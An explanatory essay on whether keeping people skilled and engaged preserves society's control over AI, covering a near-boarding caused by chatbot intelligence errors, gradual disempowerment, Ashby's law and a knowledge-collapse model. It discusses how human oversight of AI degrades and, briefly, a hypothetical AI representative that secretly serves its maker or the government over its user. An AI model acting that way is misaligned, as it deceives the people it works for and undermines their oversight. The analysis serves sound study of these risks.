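# Does Keeping People Skilled and Engaged Preserve Society's Control Over What AI Brings?

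## The claim and the three steps it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a lot of work that people used to think through themselves. They summarise documents, interpret evidence and draft decisions, and a person then approves the result. Researchers disagree about whether a society can hand over this work and still control its own affairs. An incident in the US military in the spring of 2026 shows what this handover can look like.

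During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found out how the analyst had produced it, and stopped the operation. This account comes from Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which relays a CNN report. CNN published it on 18 September 2026 and relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon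 did not answer CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so the details deserve some caution.

The incident has more than one possible explanation. The analyst responsible for interpreting the manifest passed on a false reading, which other people caught in time, but nothing in the reports suggests that the analyst had lost a skill. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that outsiders don't know whether the analyst was aware of the chatbot's misreading, or what checks the report went through as it moved up the chain. A competent analyst in a hurry might have done the same. The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because it made a guess look like the kind of document commanders were used to trusting. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources,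 comparable errors had happened before.

Some writers on AI claim that a society keeps control over the changes AI brings only if its people stay capable, keep taking part, and keep varied interests. Some sceptics accept the aim but doubt that markets and institutions will keep people that way. Others doubt that skill gives anyone control once AI does the work better.

Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that as AI improves, people will hand it more of their decisions, until deciding for themselves only produces worse outcomes. He expects their critical thinking, decision-making and even ability to care for others to fade as a result. The AI in his scenario is benevolent, and he compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a guardian manages the affairs of someone who cannot, but with all of humanity under guardianship. Krook assumes that no reward can make up for lost autonomy,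 and a reader who rejects that premise could accept his forecast without being much troubled by it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, lists the same danger as "enfeeblement", alongside mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

By October 2026 the idea had reached general news coverage. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* describes a future in which people become thoughtless "approvers" of what machines produce. It connects this future to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover.

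### How much judgement people now hand over

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give roughly 3 million US military personnel and civilian employees access to AI tools at every level of classification, Ynetnews reports. The department later said that more than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its generative AI service, and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months, according to TechRadar. The service spread very fast, but its users averaged less than one prompt each per day, so many of them must have used it lightly.

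However, counts of users and prompts are a poor measure of judgement. Asking a chatbot to lay out a report and asking it what a ship is carrying each count as one prompt, but only the second lets the chatbot decide what is true. A record of how often people check the answers would help. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials told CNN that different parts of the US government use different AI systems under different rules, and that there is no single standard for checking what the systems produce.

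Civilian institutions have also handed decisions to AI. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) describe machine learning models used to decide in real time who gets credit and which posts stay online. They also mention Diella, an AI chatbot that Albania appointed as a minister, though they say it took over the function "at least on paper".

### What it means for a society to be in control

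Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. They ask whether people can still get what they want, and observe that a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will stay hungry. In other writing about AI, "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer restrain an AI system.

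Each qualification in the definition excludes some cases. Nobody can control a plan that depends on faster-than-light travel, because such travel is not plausibly attainable. A lottery player may win, but does not control the outcome because they cannot win reliably. The definition also excludes outcomes that will happen whatever anyone does, such as the sunrise.

Chin and colleagues write the idea as a function f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s for pursuing it and returns "yes" or "no". A "yes" means that the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of reaching it, though the attempt may still fail. Someone is in control of a goal if f returns "yes" for at least one available system. A person or a country can therefore be in control of one goal and have lost control of another.

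They give four conditions for being in control:

- the ability to set goals and to reset them when circumstances change;
- a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, and acting;
- requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to match the different disturbances that arise;
- sub-goals, including those of the people and organisations involved, that are sufficiently aligned with the larger goal.

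The definition covers a person, a company or a government. Societal control is the same ability held by people acting together, who can set goals for their society, reliably reach them, and change course. It matters whose control we examine, because a government or company may be firmly in control while most of the people under it are not.

By this definition, good outcomes do not amount to control. Under Krook's benevolent guardian, people might be well fed and safe, but somebody or something else would choose the goals. The definition also supports the sceptics, because control does not require doing the work oneself. A delivery company does not steer its trucks, and a shepherd with a dog can move a herd without directing each sheep. So by this definition, a society of unskilled people could be in control, provided that they can still set goals and that the machines reliably carry them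 out. If skill matters, it is because people need it for work they cannot safely delegate, such as forming sensible goals or noticing that the machines have gone wrong.

Watson and Brezovec, two social theorists whom Chin and colleagues discuss, object that nobody controls a political system; outsiders can disturb it, but it then reacts according to its own logic. Chin and colleagues answer that the alternatives these theorists recommend, such as watching how a system behaves and shaping the conditions around it, already come close to control in the broad sense. This seems right, but their broad definition sets no threshold for "plausibly" or "reliably" and leaves both to context. Nobody can therefore measure a country's level of societal control the way one measures its unemployment, so any claim about what raises or lowers it is hard to check.

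### Skill, engagement and variety

Skill here means being able to do a task without the machine, or at least to tell good work from bad. Engagement means thinking, deciding or taking part oneself, rather than approving what a system produces. Variety is the range of skills, interests and responses that a person or a society can draw on. The three tend to go together, since people get better at what they do often and do more of what interests them, but it is possible to have one without the others.

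A skilled person may have little to do. The Week's *'Deskilling'* includes The Atlantic's comparison of the human supervisor of an AI system to a lifeguard who spends most days watching good swimmers in calm water. Such a supervisor rarely has to act, but must act fast and well when the need arises. Someone can also spend a whole day writing prompts and forwarding results without being able to tell whether any of the results are true.

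Variety can shrink while everybody is skilled and hard at work. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led early Pentagon work on AI. He said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades because the military was concentrating on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. The skill declined from disuse, not because of AI. The shortage of skilled people may even have made AI more attractive, which is the reverse of the usual account in which AI causes the loss of skill.

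Writers on the subject also use "deskilling" loosely to cover different kinds of loss. Strictly, deskilling is losing a skill because a machine now exercises it, while never-skilling is failing to acquire one because a machine did the work during training. The Week reports that Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, used the term "never-skilling" with The New York Times after a study of experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies with AI raised questions about medical students. A doctor who has grown rusty can probably recover with practice and still remembers what good work looks like, whereas a student who never learned has no such memory. If a whole generation never learns a skill, there may eventually be nobody left to teach it.

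Many skills disappear without doing any harm. Literacy weakened people's memory and calculators weakened their mental arithmetic, but The Atlantic, quoted in The Week, counts both as good trades because people gained new powers in return. It is harder to tell an obsolete skill from one that still supports something else. A reasonable test is whether the machine is reliable and always available, and whether the old practice gave people anything beyond its immediate product. By this test, writing term papers still matters, because a student who lets a machine write the paper misses practice in weighing evidence and building an argument step by step. Many clinical skills still matter simply because the machine may be unavailable, since a doctor may move to a hospital that does not have it.

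### The three steps

The argument from skill to societal control consists of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Practice keeps people capable despite AI.
2. Capable people can judge and correct what AI does.
3. That individual ability adds up to societal control.

Researchers can test the claim about practice fairly directly. They can let some people work with AI and others without it, take the AI away, and give everybody the same task. They can also compare how professionals perform before and after a tool arrives, though something else may have changed in the workplace at the same time. Evidence that unused skills fade supports only part of this step. Researchers must also show that a realistic amount of practice prevents the fading, and that people will keep practising when the machine is faster.

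To test whether capable people can correct AI, an experimenter can plant errors in a system's output and count how many of them experts and novices catch. It is just as important to count how often they reject correct answers. Where AI is better than the best human, a confident expert may do more harm than good by overruling it, and this is sceptics' main objection to the second step. Correction also takes more than skill. The officials who halted the boarding seem to have done so largely by asking where the report came from, and they had the authority to stop an operation that was already under way. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, described the opposite case to CBS News, in which something breaks and nobody is left who knows how to fix it.

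No experiment can test whether individual ability adds up to societal control. The available evidence consists of comparisons between countries, the historical record of laws and institutions, and economic models, which are only as good as their assumptions. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the other two steps, and there are good reasons to doubt that individual abilities simply add up. The Titanic, an example that Chin and colleagues use, could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but sank with five. A society might similarly lose many local abilities without visible harm and then suddenly lose something essential. Capable people can also work against each other, as when one manager in a firm dismisses staff to cut costs while another hires to raise output.

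Ability may not be what gives people a say. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper that introduced gradual disempowerment, told CBS News that states need their citizens because citizens pay taxes and fight in the military. On that view, people have influence because they are needed, so a nation of well-read, practised amateurs could satisfy the first two steps and still have little power if no employer or government needed them. Kulveit points to oil states, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be authoritarian. Comparing them with other countries is one of the few ways to test the third step, though oil states differ from their neighbours in many ways besides how they raise money.

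## How skill, engagement and variety could preserve control

Kulveit remarks that states need their citizens' taxes and military service, which might help ordinary people keep a say over what AI brings. There are at least three other ways they might keep it, and writers on AI often don't distinguish between them. People who understand a task may catch a system's mistakes. If they can manage without the system, they can refuse it or switch it off. And people with varied interests may have a better idea of what to ask of it.

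These four routes from individual ability to societal control rest on different premises, so one can fail while another holds.

| Route | What has to be true | Does it take skill? | Must anyone depend on these people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | People recognise errors in time and have the authority to act | Yes, in the task or in judging its results | No |
| Fallback | Enough people can do the work, at a cost society can bear | Yes, and in large numbers | No |
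| Leverage | Employers or states lose something if people withhold work, taxes or cooperation | Only if skill is what the employer or state lacks | Yes |
| Goal-setting | People form aims of their own, and somebody carries them out | Experience and judgement more than job skill | No, but aims without power may go nowhere |

People can also be needed without having much skill. A conscript needs little training to matter to a government that is short of soldiers.

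### Checking what a system produces

A human check catches more errors when the reviewer and the system tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a system gets 10 cases in 100 wrong and a reviewer overlooks one error in ten. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, about one error per 100 cases gets through. If the reviewer has learned to judge cases by the same patterns the system uses, all ten may get through, and a second reviewer with the same training would hardly help.

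*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how a hospital could slide from the first situation into the second. Junior radiologists study images already annotated by an AI system, so they learn to read them the way it does. Senior radiologists get out of practice and catch fewer of the errors that the system misses. The system then learns from the doctors' confirmations, which increasingly repeat its own judgements. A doctor's signature could lose its value this way without anyone noticing, because the hospital would record each confirmation as a success.

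Checking AI output takes engagement as well as skill. Chin and colleagues describe a "Tank Day" promotion for a tumbler that Starbucks launched in South Korea in May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Many people took its slogan as mockery of the country's pro-democracy movement. According to the company's internal investigation, a generative AI tool had produced the phrase when someone asked it for a rhyme. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval. Some signed off without opening the attachments, and nobody raised the historical problem. They presumably all knew what the date meant, so they lacked attention rather than knowledge. However, the slogan was reportedly added late, without going through approval, and if so, even attentive reviewers could not have caught it.

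The problem is harder if AI systems become far more capable than the people checking them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI labour to be too fast, extensive and complex for close human oversight, and suspect that any review of its decisions may rely on more AI. For example, a radiologist's training would be of little use in checking a system that read a million scans an hour and was right more often than she was.

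One reply is that people usually check work by its results and seldom by redoing it. In the online essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give the example of a chief executive, who may stay in charge even though someone on the staff is better at each of the executive's tasks. Patients can likewise tell that they are still in pain without knowing any medicine. Checking results works when they are quick and easy to see, but it works badly for a pension fund or a change in the law, where a bad result may take decades to appear and have many possible causes.

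Oversight also takes more than occasional checks. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on the oversight of AI agents, argues that a single audit is unsuited to a fleet of agents because they keep producing new behaviour afterwards. To enforce a legal condition, an overseer has to make it measurable, have a channel for observing it, connect the observation to a decision rule, and tie the rule to an intervention. Software can do most of the monitoring, but people still have to decide what to measure and recognise a bad result. This takes less skill than outperforming the machine, though people may find even that difficult if they have never done the work themselves.

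### Doing without the system

Only people who can do the work without AI can take it back when AI does it badly, as happened at the payments company Klarna. Chin and colleagues recount that Klarna's AI assistant reportedly did the work of 700 customer-service agents and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. By the company's own figures, it resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for humans. Service then got much worse, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had gone too far and committed to hiring people again.

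Klarna could reverse course because plenty of people still knew how to deal with customers. A firm that has dismissed its skilled staff can usually find others, but a whole society cannot hire from outside itself. The fallback route therefore works only if enough people in the society already have the skills when the system fails. For example, a hundred enthusiasts who can still navigate by the stars could not replace all the navigators of a merchant fleet.

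Chin and colleagues suggest that organisations treat an AI system like an employee who can be promoted, demoted or dismissed. An organisation would extend the system's responsibilities in small steps until it does worse than the people it replaced, then move it back to the last position where it succeeded. The organisation would also keep a plan for restoring the old capacity in case the system has to be removed. This is sensible, but it assumes that the organisation notices the decline before the former staff have forgotten the work or found other jobs.

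The fallback route also assumes that a society could bear the losses from going without AI. It may know how to run its ports or its tax office without AI and still find those losses too great. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms which keep strict human oversight will lose business to firms which hand control to AI, and that states face the same pressure in defence and diplomacy. Individuals may also find it hard to opt out, much as they already need a lawyer to deal with the legal system. A test of the fallback route should therefore measure how long people could do without a system and what they would lose by doing so. Being able to manage for a week while engineers repair a fault is valuable, but it would not let a country turn down a technology that its rivals have adopted.

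### How much variety is enough

The two routes so far depend on people having suitable responses when something goes wrong. The principle of requisite variety quantifies how many responses they need. It comes from W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, the study of regulation and control in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) treated regulation as something like a game between a regulator and the disturbances it faces. His best-known summary, which the Cybernetics Society quotes, is that "only variety can destroy variety".

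In an example table, the 12 rows are kinds of disturbance and the four columns are the responses the regulator can make. Each cell holds the outcome of meeting that disturbance with that response. The regulator sees which disturbance has occurred and then chooses a response. The essential assumption is that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so meeting two different disturbances with the same response always produces different outcomes.

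Whatever strategy the regulator follows, it has to cover 12 disturbances with four responses, so at least one response must serve for three or more disturbances. By the assumption, those disturbances lead to different outcomes, so the regulator cannot get below three outcomes. If it loses two responses, one of the remaining two must serve for at least six disturbances, and the minimum rises to six outcomes. Holding everything to a single outcome would take 12 responses.

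As a ratio, which is how *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013) restates Ashby's bound, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Here that gives 12/4 = 3 and 12/2 = 6. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the logarithmic form:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the logarithms of the numbers of outcomes, disturbances and responses. K is the variety that passive buffering removes before the regulator acts, as thick walls even out the temperature of a house. With logarithms to base 2 and no buffering, the example becomes 3.58 − 2 = 1.58, which is the logarithm of 3. Halving the number of responses or doubling the number of disturbances raises the minimum V(E) by one unit.

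The result is a minimum, so a regulator with poorly chosen responses will do worse. The limit may also be harmless, since three different outcomes might all be acceptable. The assumption about columns often fails in practice, because one response can cover two disturbances. A hospital generator, for example, deals equally well with a storm and with sabotage. Nobody has a list of the disturbances a society faces. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* describes its own use of the law as an application and not a proof, and any use of it for whole societies should be just as modest. Still, losing responses narrows what a regulator can achieve, even if it uses the remaining ones perfectly.

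Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system *can* do, from effective variety, which is what it *will* do. Only effective variety counts towards Ashby's law, which is why engagement matters as well as skill. A thermostat connected to a powerful heater fails if it measures the temperature only once a year. Similarly, a country whose doctors could all spot a misdiagnosis, but who approve whatever appears on the screen, has plenty of intrinsic variety and very little effective variety. Chin and colleagues argue that a democracy also loses some of its capacity to correct itself if elections are too far apart or voters cannot remove a dangerous leader between them.

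Ashby's law also supplies the best argument against worrying about individual skills. Tools add responses, and Ashby ended his book with a chapter called "Amplifying Regulation". Suppose the regulator gives up two of its four responses and gains a tool that supplies eight new ones. It now has ten, and the minimum number of outcomes falls from three to two. Brynjolfsson (2022) makes the claim more generally in *The Turing Trap*, writing that people and machines together can undoubtedly do far more tasks than people alone. A society might therefore lose one skill after another and still become better at handling trouble.

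By the same arithmetic, if the tool stops working, the regulator is left with two responses and at least six outcomes, which is worse than before it had the tool. Relying on the tool is a good trade if failures are rare and short, or if they affect one place at a time while the rest of society carries on, but a bad one if the tool can fail everywhere at once or its owner can withdraw it.

Chin and colleagues see this second danger as one facing humanity as a whole. They argue that civilisation is resilient because its many peoples and institutions do things differently and fail for unrelated reasons, so no single shock brings them all down. They compare this to an ecosystem in which one species thrives while another declines. They cite an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies supplied 88% of the market for connecting business software to large language models. Developers train these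 models on overlapping data and build them in similar ways. As more decisions pass through the models, errors that many people would have made separately give way to errors shared by a few systems, so a single flaw can cause widespread harm.

The real-world example is weaker than the reasoning. In March 2026, Amazon's storefront failed several times within a few days, after the company had made its in-house coding agent mandatory for most engineers and cut many corporate jobs. Internal documents linked AI-assisted changes to the failures, but Amazon publicly disputed that its AI tools were at fault. Even if they were, a few days of failures at one company are little evidence of how resilient a civilisation is.

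Chin and colleagues mostly propose remedies that apply to companies. Banking regulators already require more capital from banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. They sort these banks into five classes and keep the top one empty to deter any bank from growing into it. Similarly, AI companies might take on heavier obligations as more of society relies on them, while governments help new competitors enter the market. These remedies don't require ordinary people to be skilled, and ten AI suppliers with unrelated weaknesses would restore some of the lost variety. But if all ten train their systems on much the same data, their weaknesses may be related. People trained in different schools and trades are then a useful second source of variety, although they share errors too.

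### Being needed

The argument about leverage is the most ambitious of the four, and it applies even if nobody catches a mistake. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states mostly provide roughly what people want. They call this "alignment" and see two sources for it. The explicit source is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The implicit source is these systems' dependence on human labour and thought, which means they have to keep people alive, reasonably content and able to work.

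People influence the economy through their spending and their labour. US consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because the buyer earned a wage too. If AI does the work, workers stop earning those wages, and their wishes as consumers count for less. Explicit tools of control then weaken along with this implicit influence. A strike has no force when the employer can run the plant without the strikers, and a boycott needs customers with money to withhold.

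The argument about culture is that beliefs and practices have always needed people to carry them on, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. This limit ruled out the worst beliefs and practices, though it didn't guarantee good ones. It would weaken if AI systems came to create, select and pass on ideas among themselves.

Besides taxpayers and soldiers, states need officials, who can use discretion when they apply the law. Police officers may refuse orders, and soldiers recruited from the population may refuse to attack it. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would remove both restraints. Kulveit and colleagues class oil states as "rentier states", whose governments already need their people less.

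Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy system to make up for a failing one, for instance by having the state tax AI profits and share them out, moves the burden without removing it. Citizens would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. Their incomes could even rise as their influence fell. The paper calls this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford land, energy or food.

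The paper reasons from incentives and does not measure anything. It concedes that the implicit source of alignment is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen it missing. Its weakest assumption may be that people would not resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper's feedback loops only make matters worse, and that it depicts a society moving towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back, perhaps well before the technology was ready, so events could take a different course or reverse.

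Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they argue that companies enriched by AI would use their wealth to influence law and opinion, and that AI surveillance could stop protest before it had any effect. The disagreement is partly about timing. Resistance is most likely to succeed while governments and employers still need the people who resist, so Jedlička's objection is strong early in the process and weaker later.

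Brynjolfsson explains how skill gives people leverage. When AI augments workers by letting them do things they could not do before, it complements them, and they remain indispensable. An employer pays more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. When AI instead replicates what workers already do, it substitutes for them, and they lose bargaining power in politics as well as at work. Augmentation has dominated for most of the past two centuries, during which the market price of an hour's labour has risen more than tenfold.

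He argues that no single brain can hold the knowledge needed to run even a medium-sized business, so useful knowledge has had to be spread over many people, and economic and political power has spread with it. Economists who study incomplete contracts, which cannot specify in advance everything that might happen, have shown that whoever owns an indispensable asset gets a say in decisions. Knowledge in a person's head is such an asset, because nobody can take it away or sell it. A company that turns that knowledge into software can own, copy and concentrate it. By this reasoning, an expert can lose leverage without losing any skill, because a machine has learned to do the same thing.

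Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap" is a situation in which wealth and power are so concentrated that people without power cannot improve their position. He accepts that a fully automated economy could share its output widely. But the recipients would depend on the decisions of whoever controlled the machines, and would have little power to object if their share shrank. He named the trap after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human, because he thinks researchers and firms focus too much on imitating people and too little on extending what people can do.

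Erik Brynjolfsson takes some comfort from a study of 950 occupations he did with Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock. They found that machine learning could do at least some of the tasks in most of the occupations, but not all of the tasks in any of them. The study predates today's chatbots and AI agents, so it offers little reassurance now.

Drago and Laine carry the same concern further. Their "intelligence curse", a play on the resource curse that afflicts some oil-rich countries, is the loss of any incentive for powerful states and companies to invest in people once AI supplies what people used to supply. They propose three kinds of remedy:

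- **Avert.** Build defences against AI-enabled disasters, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and rewriting insecure software. They fear that a catastrophe would otherwise give governments a reason to centralise control over AI.
- **Diffuse.** Spread AI widely, in forms that make people more productive. This includes tools that leave direction and judgement to the user, models that a small business can adapt with its own local knowledge, and a ban on AI systems owning assets or sitting on company boards.
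- **Democratise.** Strengthen institutions through campaign finance reform, faster courts and legislatures, and AI "digital advocates" that inform policymakers about what citizens want.

The most damaging objection is that people gain no leverage from skills nobody needs. Drago and Laine do not really dispute this. They say that human augmentation is no lasting fix, and that people will eventually be left with delegating, owning and deciding what is worth pursuing. Keeping people productive is meant to give many of them time to acquire property in the AI economy, and voters time to strengthen their institutions, before their bargaining power runs out. They add that if even a small fraction of people remained economically valuable, states would still have reason to educate everyone to find them. That might keep schools open, but it would give little leverage to the pupils who turned out not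 to be in that fraction.

It is uncertain how much time society could gain by keeping people skilled and engaged, but it is probably less than a 2025 forecast suggested. That forecast extrapolated from measurements by METR, an organisation that tracks the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, and predicted that AI would take almost seven years to manage month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, found that task length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. These figures are for tasks that AI systems complete half the time, so they don't directly give a new date, but they suggest a shorter period.

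It is also disputed whether better tools for people would lengthen the period at all. *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, a post on an internet forum, argues that they probably would not, because businesses already have huge incentives to build such tools and the resulting growth would also speed up AI. In a reply below the post, one of the two people who wrote *The Intelligence Curse* said that the direction of technology depends a good deal on culture and on particular people, and that computer interfaces would be much worse today if Steve Jobs had never lived. Another commenter thought that a machine that really could replace a worker would almost always be worth more than one that helped a worker. If that is right, a society would have to give up a great deal of wealth every year to keep its people needed.

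### Knowing what to want

Even a society with perfectly obedient machines has to decide what to tell them to do. Brynjolfsson offers a relevant thought experiment, though he uses it to make a point about economic value. Suppose the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and unlimited clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but their health and living standards would have been far below ours. They did not have most of what we value now, and machines that satisfied all their existing wishes would not have given them new ones.

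People with varied interests notice different losses. Somebody who keeps bees notices that the insects have gone, and somebody who follows the local council notices that nobody reports on it any more. Neither needs to be an expert or do anything an employer would pay for. They have a reason to look, and they remember how things were. If everyone spent their time on the same few amusements, a society could lose many things without any complaint reaching the people or machines in charge.

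This argument assumes that people's wants are to some extent their own. Kulveit and colleagues admit that this is awkward, since culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them. People who have grown up with AI-made entertainment may sincerely want more of it. Varied experience gives them something to compare it with but cannot guarantee that they choose freely.

Societal control requires people to act together, which is harder when they want different things. Chin and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which giving a group's members more variety makes the group more flexible but also makes their goals more likely to conflict. For example, a union gives a delivery company's drivers more options, but management sees it as a source of misalignment. Chin and colleagues answer that goals need to be compatible only where they affect each other. The company has no reason to mind if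 a driver is learning the guitar outside working hours. Similarly, a society can allow any number of private interests and needs agreement only on what it must decide collectively.

For those common decisions, Chin and colleagues recommend going slowly. They cite the United Nations' development goals as evidence that humanity can set its own aims, and suggest that the slowness people complain about in such bodies may be an advantage when AI influences the choice. For organisations, they propose that AI might supply analysis for high-level decisions without directly suggesting goals. Such a rule protects the habit of choosing but cannot make anyone act on what people choose, so goal-setting also needs support from votes, property or one of the other routes.

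### AI that acts for people

Perhaps people could keep control without much skill of their own if each had an AI system that faithfully pursued their interests. *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse"* makes the boldest case for this, arguing that most of the problem would be solved if everyone had a capable and loyal AI representative early enough. The representative could invest a person's savings as skilfully as anybody else's. It could warn them that shareholders were losing control of a company, or voters of a democracy. It could also point out when they would probably change their mind on reflection, which would help them set goals. The writer ranks this well above efforts to make people themselves more productive. Kulveit and colleagues also list AI delegates as a possible remedy, without claiming that they would be sufficient.

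To make representatives trustworthy, the post proposes requiring AI companies to let outside firms customise their models in depth. These firms would then compete to offer the version that served its user most faithfully. The writer spent about an hour and a half on the post and presents its ideas as quick guesses.

Commenters immediately raised objections. One argued that while AI is still limited, skilled and wealthy users get more out of it, so corporate legal teams and government departments would outmanoeuvre everybody else, and that by the time AI is so good that the user's skill no longer matters, most people would already have lost their influence. The same commenter asked what a representative could do for a labourer who had lost their job to robots and had nothing left to bargain with. Another doubted that representatives would be equally powerful. If a citizen has one old model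 and the government runs tens of thousands of copies of a newer one, the government's systems may persuade the citizen's representative to side with them.

The best reply in the discussion was that governments and companies want different things, so if several of them have powerful AI, some will find it useful to side with ordinary people. That is plausible where power is already divided. But such allies look for votes, money or cooperation in return, so this works only if people still have something to offer. Representatives could help people use the leverage they have, but it is much less clear that they could create any.

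AI representatives would also need checking. One that secretly put its maker's or the government's interests ahead of its user's would be worse than none. Most users would struggle to discover this because they could not examine the model themselves, but they could compare its advice with a rival's or rely on independent testers, as they do with medicines. A society that took this path would need far fewer people who understand investment or law, but it would depend heavily on the few who could tell a loyal system from a disloyal one, and on whoever employed them.

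## Why markets may let skills and shared knowledge run down

Even a society that relied on a few experts would need some people to become experts. That takes years of effort, which people mostly make to earn more, do their own work well, or satisfy their curiosity. Other people benefit too, because those who learn also answer questions, write down what they find and train their juniors, mostly without payment. Economists call such an unpaid benefit a learning externality. If AI weakens people's own reasons for learning, the benefit to everyone else may also shrink, without anyone choosing that outcome.

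*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical model. It shows that shared knowledge can run down to nothing if people respond to AI in a particular way. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't measure whether they do. Even so, posts on social media soon claimed it proved that AI would destroy human knowledge, according to *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026).

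### How one person's learning helps everyone else

The model divides knowledge into two kinds. General knowledge is useful to a whole community, like what doctors know about diseases and treatments. Context-specific knowledge concerns a single case, like one patient's symptoms. The two are complements, so each is worth more alongside the other. The model also assumes that context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge, since a doctor who sees the symptoms but doesn't understand the disease may be unable to treat it.

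In each period, everyone guesses two numbers, one representing the truth about the world in general and the other the truth about their own case. A guess counts as right if it is within one unit of the truth. Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error, so higher precision means smaller errors. X is the precision of the community's general knowledge, and Y is the precision of a person's knowledge of their own case.

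When people make an effort to learn, they get a private signal about their own case and add a small public signal to general knowledge. For example, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working program, and a write-up of the solution would mostly help other people. The community is so large that no individual's effort noticeably changes general knowledge, so people in the model ignore the benefit to others when they decide how hard to work.

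AI enters the model as a recommendation about each person's own case:

Y = 1/σ² + λe + τ

Here 1/σ² is what people know about their case before they do anything, e is their effort, λ is how much each unit of effort reveals, and τ is the accuracy of the AI. Effort and AI add to the same total, so one can substitute for the other. People increase their effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. This first-order condition is:

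Δ · G(X) · λ · g(Y) = e^(α−1)

The left side is the benefit of a little more effort. Δ is the extra value of getting both guesses right, G(X) is the chance of getting the general guess right, and g(Y) is how much a little more precision raises the chance of getting one's own case right. The right side is the cost of the next unit of effort, and α, which is greater than one, determines how steeply that cost rises.

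The formula for g is g(Y) = φ(√Y)/√Y, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Suppose Y is 1 before a person makes any effort, so g is about 0.242. An AI system with an accuracy of 3 raises Y to 4 and lowers g to about 0.027, which makes the return to the first unit of effort about nine times smaller. The person is still better off, because their chance of getting their own case right rises from 68% to 95% without any work. In the model, people who ease off are making a sensible choice, but it leaves others with less shared knowledge to draw on.

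### When the stock runs down to nothing

General knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and new financial products appear. The model's law of motion combines this ageing with what people add:

1/X′ = 1/(X + kIe) + Σ²

X′ is the stock in the next period, k is how much a unit of effort adds to it, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. If Σ² is 0.1 and everyone stops learning, a stock of 1 falls to a half after ten periods and a quarter after thirty, and the chance of getting the general guess right falls from 68% to 52% and then to 38%. This happens even if nobody forgets anything, because what people know fits the world less well as the world changes.

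A steady state is a stock of general knowledge that stays the same from one period to the next. Zero is always a steady state, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. In that state, the AI system still gives accurate advice about each case, but the advice is useless without general knowledge. Nobody has a reason to start learning again, because G(0) is zero, which makes the left side of the first-order condition zero.

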